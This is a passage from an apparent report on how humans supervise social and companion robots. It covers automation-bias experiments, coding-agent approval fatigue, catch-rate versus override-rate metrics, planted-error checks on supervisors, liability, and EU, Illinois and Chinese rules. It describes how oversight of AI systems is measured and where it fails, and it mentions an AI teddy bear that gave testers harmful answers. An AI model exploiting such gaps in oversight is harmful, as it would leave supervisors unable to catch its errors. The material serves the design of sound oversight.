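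When the robot disagreed, people reversed 58% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some of their own judgement. Those who reversed their answers had also been less sure of them at first. Whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen made no detectable difference.

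*When Robots Err*, Nguyen's November 2025 dissertation, reports two experiments in which people complied with faulty robots. Nguyen attributes this to people comparing their own ability with the robot's and concluding that the robot is better. The effect was stronger for emotional tasks. Therapists do emotional work, and they are often unsure.

Other studies are more reassuring. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes 50 men who each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot. Their trust fell when it began to interrupt them, argue illogically and drift off the subject, and it fell further when the robot had been expressive. People evidently notice a robot's social blunders when the blunders are frequent and aimed at them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's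 moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, people's own accounts of their independence are weaker evidence than Holbrook and colleagues' record of what participants did.

All these experiments tested users or bystanders, not trained supervisors. The dormitory residents had a few seconds to deal with a machine they had never seen before, and Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right. A therapist has seen the robot make mistakes, has the job of overruling it, and gets some feedback from the child. The experiments suggest that supervisors could also defer to a robot, but they can't show how often supervisors do.

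### When a human check improves on the software

Studies of other automated systems help explain when people should overrule a machine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's answer. On average, people with software did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a measure similar to *d*), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

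People and software together outperformed either alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the software alone when the software was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, software 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task in the same experiment was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, software 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

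A therapist is probably better than a robot at judging whether a boy can take a correction at a given moment, so her veto should help there. She may be worse than good software at spotting a false statement in a fluent answer about dinosaurs. If software becomes better than she is at judging most sentences, her vetoes could start to make the average session worse. The experiments end in 2023, and this has become more likely since then. But the experiments measured average performance, and a supervisor may still be worth having if she prevents a few very harmful remarks, even if she also makes some needless interruptions.

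### When approval becomes routine

Programmers who use coding agents often have to approve actions such as running a command or opening a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. By analogy, a therapist who checks a robot's script line by line before a session may not review the actions the robot proposes during it with the same care.

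Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. The percentages are rough because people estimated their own habits, but the results suggest that a training session about past accidents won't be enough to make supervisors attentive.

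Approval requests can be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned off the requests, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because these are all reports of accidents, they can't show how often approval works, but SPARC's teacher also complained about the number of proposals.

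### What the override rate hides

When a clinic wants to know whether its supervisor is checking the robot's proposed actions, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of those actions that she rejects or replaces. But this rate doesn't show whether she would have approved the other actions even if they had been wrong.

Suppose a robot proposes 200 actions, of which 10 are bad, and two supervisors each reject 20. One supervisor picks the 20 at random, while the other reads the proposed actions before choosing which to reject.

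| | Rejects at random | Reads the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions rejected, out of 10 | 1 on average | 8 |
| Good actions rejected, out of 190 | 19 on average | 12 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 10% | 80% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 6.3% |
| Bad actions that reach the child | 9 on average | 2 |

The two measures that tell these supervisors apart are

catch rate = bad actions rejected / all bad actions

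false-rejection rate = good actions rejected / all good actions.

If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then

override rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

Many combinations of *c* and *f* produce the same override rate. If a supervisor's decisions are unrelated to the quality of the action, *c* and *f* are equal. Both could be 10%, for example, or zero if the supervisor approves everything. The gap between *c* and *f* is therefore a better sign of real checking than the override rate. It is zero for the random supervisor and about 74 percentage points for the one who reads.

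A falling override rate is equally ambiguous. Suppose the software improves until only two of the 200 proposals are bad, while the attentive supervisor's catch and false-rejection rates stay the same. She will now reject about 14 proposals instead of 20. A manager who saw only that drop could not tell whether the robot had improved or the supervisor had stopped reading the proposals.

Measuring the catch rate requires many proposals because bad ones are rare. If a supervisor catches eight out of 10 bad proposals, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. To estimate a rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, a clinic would need about 60 bad proposals. If 5% of proposals are bad, it would have to collect about 1,200 to find that many.

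Someone also has to decide which proposals were bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately about how risky 125 actions by coding agents were, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Therapists may agree no better about whether a sentence was too harsh for a particular child. A clinic could calculate the catch rate using only the sentences that independent therapists agree were bad, and discuss the disputed ones separately.

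A clinic needs to record the supervisor's opinion before she sees the robot's proposal to tell whether she deferred to the robot or missed its error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes measuring automation bias by counting how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct judgement. Similarly, during training, a therapist could watch a recorded session and write down what the robot should say next before seeing what it proposed. If she writes "wait for him to calm down" and then approves the robot's "try again", she has deferred.

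### Catch rates in an approval experiment

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, collected the figures needed to calculate both rates, though for AI agents rather than robots. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent proposed sending a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, so only someone who knew what had gone into the file could see the problem.

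Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

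With the short description, people missed more than half of the bad actions even though they had nothing else to do. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising that information seemed to help further, but after adjustment the interval for the difference of about eight points included no effect.

If these rates held for the robot with 10 bad proposals in 200, a therapist using the best screen would catch about three more bad actions than one using the short description, but would also reject about 11 more good ones. That would probably be worthwhile if the bad actions were cruel remarks, but not if they were badly timed congratulations. The rates might not hold, because people who see a bad action half the time have more reason to stay alert than a therapist who sees one in every 20 proposals. A therapist also can't spend half a minute checking each sentence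 while a child waits.

A social robot's screen could still use this idea. It could show the note "Brother died in March" beside the sentence "Will you show your brother?", so the therapist would not have to remember the death while reading.

### Prompts and selective approval

Prompts with reasons have the best evidence in conversation, because Kawai and colleagues tested them with people who were talking to a machine. They should help most with hesitation and less with hurtful remarks, since all four triggers detect dull conversations rather than harmful ones. If a robot asked a bereaved child "Will you show your brother?", the software would count that as a follow-up question, which it treats as a good sign.

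Supervisors may also stop looking for problems between prompts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in settings such as aviation have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. A clinic that introduces prompts should therefore check whether supervisors still catch errors that don't trigger a prompt.

The wording of the reason also matters. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* and found that a robot's explanations made people more likely to follow it when its directions differed from the crowd's movement. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations did not significantly change how well people and software performed together. It seems safer for the screen to show the therapist evidence of trouble, such as "he has covered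 his ears", than an argument for the robot's proposal.

Requiring active approval only for risky actions should leave a supervisor with more attention for each decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a version for AI agents, in which software blocks actions that are never acceptable, allows low-risk ones, and refers the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. A spoken sentence can't be undone, so for a talking robot the classification would have to depend almost entirely on the possible damage.

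This is an untested design proposal. Like the alerts from the stroke-rehabilitation robot TIAGo, it lets software decide what the therapist checks. Requiring active approval also doesn't ensure that people read what they approve, since many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study pressed the button without looking closely.

### Planted errors, shifts and recordings

Mitchell and colleagues draw on automation research to propose several ways to keep overseers of AI agents alert, but they don't test them. One is to plant known errors and record whether the overseer catches them. With a robot, the software would have to discard each planted sentence whatever the therapist decided, so that a child never heard it. At one planted error per session, a clinic would have about 60 results after 60 sessions, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the therapist catches them.

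That estimate might be too high, because planted errors make bad proposals more common, which may keep her more alert than usual, and because she may learn to recognise them. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to raise their scores. If a clinic rewarded only the catch rate, a therapist could get a perfect score by cancelling every proposal, so the clinic should also check for false rejections.

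Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, shorter shifts and rotating people between tasks. These would probably help a therapist in her sixth session of the day, but the paper doesn't establish how long a shift should be. To find out, a clinic could compare the share of the robot's errors that therapists catch early and late in the day. Slowing the robot down is less certain to help, because *Stuck on Suggestions* describes mixed findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

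Giving supervisors authority to stop the robot without penalty addresses hesitation most directly, though the evidence for it is indirect. Kawai and colleagues' pilot operators had permission to interrupt and still held back, so a general statement in a contract is unlikely to be enough. Their later operator had a specific instruction at a specific moment. A clinic could give similar instructions in advance, such as "if he covers his ears, stop the robot", and have supervisors practise following them. Mitchell and colleagues add that an organisation should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and should not assign oversight to someone who benefits when the machine's output is accepted.

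Reviewing recordings can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Even with software, where logging is easy, only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

The reviewer needs to sample approved sentences as well as rejected ones. In the example of 200 proposals, the random supervisor's 180 approvals contain nine bad actions on average and the attentive supervisor's contain two. Nobody would find this difference by reading only the rejections. If a patient does not want a camera, as with some of the children who use Mobirobot, the clinic could keep a log of the robot's proposals and the therapist's decisions. A reviewer could spot a cruel sentence in the log but could not tell whether a boy had covered his ears.

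## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

If a robot's log contains a cruel sentence, it usually also contains the name of the supervisor who approved it. The log records her approval but not how long she had to read the sentence, which may have been two seconds.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by design.

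One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had left the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to explaining the accident by those mistakes alone.

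She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests.

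### A takeover two seconds before the harm

Suppose a widower talks to a companion robot every evening. One night he says he has stopped taking his heart tablets because there is no point any more. The software does not detect his despair, so the robot asks about the weather, and he goes quiet. The software then calls a remote operator, who is busy with another of her four robots and connects 31 seconds later. Her screen shows "user silent" and his last few words. Two seconds after she connects, the robot says a sentence the software had already queued, "It's good to make your own choices!" The log records that a human was in control when the robot spoke. The man takes no tablets that week and ends up in hospital.

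| | What they could have prevented | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Some of the harm afterwards, by asking about the tablets or calling for help | The sentence, which she had no time to read and stop |
| Care provider | The long wait, by giving her fewer robots; her ignorance, by putting his medical history on her screen | The software's choice of words |
| Manufacturer | The sentence, by clearing the queue when an operator connects; the late call, by treating remarks about stopping medicine as an alarm | The operator's workload, if the care provider ignored its advice |

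The operator was not morally responsible for the sentence under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because she could neither foresee nor stop it. But if she read "stopped taking my tablets" during the next five minutes and then chatted about football, she shares the blame for what followed. An investigator therefore needs to know when she connected, when the sentence appeared on her screen, and when her controls began to work.

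### Someone to hold to account

Defenders of supervision can reply that a named supervisor also gives the injured person someone to hold to account. Without one, the widower's daughter would have to deal with a care provider, a robot maker and the supplier of the robot's language model, each of which could blame the other two. A named nurse can tell her what happened and may risk losing a professional licence. A supervisor who expects to answer for a robot's actions also has good reason to refuse to supervise four robots at once.

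This is a strong argument for naming somebody, but it gives little reason to choose the operator. She can describe what she saw, but she can't explain why the queue didn't clear, and she probably can't pay for his care. It would help the daughter more to name a manager who decides how many robots each operator covers and can take a robot out of use. The operator should still have to give an honest account of her own part.

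The law does not always settle how to divide the blame. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists two open problems: who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm, and where to draw the line between human and machine authority in care and medicine.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has unusually detailed rules on supervision, but they cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

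- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, such as a clinic or school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That duty would help the operator in the example, because the care provider would have to justify giving her four robots and almost no information.

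Some of these requirements don't suit a talking robot well, because nobody can reverse a spoken sentence and a sudden halt can upset a child. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not seem to be more careful when they knew about the dangers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a human in the loop, so a provider could argue that a therapist who watches the robot and can press a stop button is enough.

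### Which social robots count as high-risk

A robot can be high-risk under the Act because of what its maker intends it to do or because of the product law that covers it. The Act does not mention social robots as a class.

| Robot | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot sold as a treatment for autistic children | Yes, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it | Medical device |
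| A classroom robot that tests pupils and uses the results to choose their next lesson | Probably | Education is a listed use |
| A care robot that infers sadness from a resident's face or voice | Probably | Emotion recognition is a listed use |
| A teddy bear that chats | Probably not | Its conversation is not a safety function |
| A robot that gives directions or recommends souvenirs | Probably not | No listed use |

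Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that reads frustration in a child's face might therefore be illegal in an ordinary classroom but legal in a clinic as a high-risk system. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, so it excludes software that judges mood only from a transcript.

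For toys, the outcome depends largely on the term "safety component". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the term's meaning. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant solely for convenience or user assistance does not count, even inside a regulated product. Software that stops a toy robot from crushing a finger could qualify, but the language model that might tell a child something harmful probably would not. A separate Toy Safety Regulation will require makers to consider children's mental health, but only from August 2030.

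A provider can also argue that a listed use poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and regulators can ask to see it.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

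| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to let people know that they are dealing with AI |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as education and emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

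In December 2026, no clinic or school in the EU has a duty under Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act to supervise a social robot, but medical device, data protection and negligence law still apply.

Older models may be exempt for much longer. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly, so a private school could buy a new robot in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. Older models intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing a robot's language model is a significant change, and for a talking robot it surely should be.

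### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, is mainly about physical safety. Its most relevant rule requires machines that move around by themselves to have, where applicable, a supervisory function. This function must send information to a remote supervisor, alert that person to danger, and let them stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. This requirement is stricter than anything in Article 14, but it addresses physical danger and does not cover what a robot tells people.

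Makers must also account for psychological stress from interacting with a machine. This requirement appears among the rules on moving parts, so it applies more clearly to a robot that looms over a patient than to one that insults the patient. The Regulation also excludes many household appliances that other laws cover, so it is unclear whether it covers a humanoid robot used at home.

The omnibus took machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The Regulation may therefore apply to a robot for its first year and a half without any rules modelled on Article 14. A robot that also performs a listed use, such as emotion recognition, still seems to come under Article 14 from December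 2027.

### Telling people who is speaking

Since August 2026, providers in the EU have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that this duty was not postponed. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes similar duties in California, New York and China.

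These laws address the fear that someone will mistake software for a person. With a robot, people are at least as likely to mistake a human operator for software. Few would take a plastic humanoid for a human being, but many would not guess that an operator in another city is choosing its words. None of these AI disclosure duties expressly requires a company to say when an operator has taken over, and a notice that says "you are talking to an AI" becomes false when the operator starts to speak.

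In Europe, data protection law partly fills this gap. A company that collects personal data through a robot's camera or microphone must tell people who is collecting it, why, and who will receive it. This requirement should cover an operator who watches live video. But the company may put this information in an app that only the owner sees.

### Illinois: the therapist has to do the therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, is much stricter than Article 14. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. They may use AI for administrative work, but it may draft recommendations or treatment plans only if they review and approve them. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

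The law does not mention robots, but it does not limit AI to screens either. Using a robot driven by a language model to comfort a depressed teenager during treatment appears to break the law, even with a therapist watching. Passive approval would probably not change this, because the software would still be talking to the client. Under active approval, a therapist could argue that she is the one communicating and the robot is only her instrument. No court appears to have ruled on this. The ban on detecting emotions would also affect the DREAM design, which estimates a child's engagement and motivation, even if a therapist carefully checked the results.

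Illinois does not rely on a supervisor to catch bad sentences during therapy, because the software is not supposed to speak them. As a result, clinics there may be unable to use supervised robots that could help. The law also does little to protect people who confide in a companion robot at home if its maker does not offer it as therapy.

### China: a human takeover that disappeared

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. Article 11 of the draft required providers to have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

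The regulator and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Article 13 no longer mentions a human takeover. If a user is clearly in a situation that threatens life or health, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help, and promptly reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider could apparently meet the requirement to intervene with software.

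The final version no longer guarantees that a person will join the conversation, but it covers more kinds of danger and applies even if the user has not explicitly proposed suicide. A call to his daughter might have helped the widower more than an operator who knew nothing about him. But calling family could also frighten someone who confided in the robot because he did not want them to know.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction through text, images, sound, video or other forms. They do not name robots, but 段 and colleagues conclude that a companion robot or a child's AI toy can fall under several Chinese rules at once, including these. Customer service and education are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the rules would not normally cover a shop robot. The rules ban virtual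 relatives and partners for children, and require a parent's consent for other services of this kind if the child is under 14.

The rules are less clear about who has to comply. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise them for leaving the position of the regulated parties uncertain, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. For a companion robot in a care home, the provider could be the home, the manufacturer or the company that supplies the language model. The penalties are also small for a large company. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health, although regulators can also order a service to stop.

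Companies may respond to rules like these by withdrawing a product instead of supervising it better. Just Security reports that the two largest Chinese AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their customised characters around the day the rules took effect, with about ten days' notice. Some users lost characters they had talked to for years. A lonely person might feel a similar loss if their robot suddenly stopped being a companion.

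### What each rule demands of supervision

| Rule | Must a supervisor exist? | Must the supervisor be able to act? | Must anyone show that supervision works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by overriding and stopping the system | Partly; providers must test and document their safety measures, but there is no minimum catch rate |
| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | Yes, where the supervisory function is relevant | Yes, by stopping or moving the machine | Partly; makers must show that the machine is safe, not that supervisors catch bad speech |
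| Illinois | Yes, a licensed professional | Yes, by conducting the therapy and approving plans | No |
| China, draft | Yes, in a suicide or self-harm crisis | Yes, by taking over | Partly; safety assessments would have covered takeovers |
| China, final | Not in the conversation itself | The provider must intervene, but not necessarily through a person | Partly; safety assessments cover how providers detect and handle crises |

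None of these rules requires a company to plant errors and count how many its supervisors catch. A regulator could require such a test without a new legal principle, because Article 14 already requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". The technical standards that the Commission is still waiting for would be a natural place to define "effectively" for robots that talk.

### Incidents and compensation

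The best-known cases so far involve toys. In 2017, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, as a concealed transmitting device. Its Bluetooth connection was unprotected, so a stranger nearby could listen to a child or speak through the doll. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual subjects with them. The testers got these replies by talking to the bear at length, with no supervisor to stop them. FoloToy suspended sales.

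Neither case decided who pays when a robot's words hurt someone. A Florida lawsuit over a companion chatbot, not a robot, gives some indication. According to 段 and colleagues, the court refused to accept, at an early stage, that the software's output was automatically protected speech, and it allowed product liability claims about the app's design.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Another person's mistake does not reduce that liability if the defect also contributed to the harm. The widower could therefore claim against the manufacturer for the uncleared queue even if the operator had also handled the call badly, so blaming her would protect the manufacturer less. He would still have to show a defect and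 an injury. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a child who cried all evening over something a robot said would probably not be compensated.
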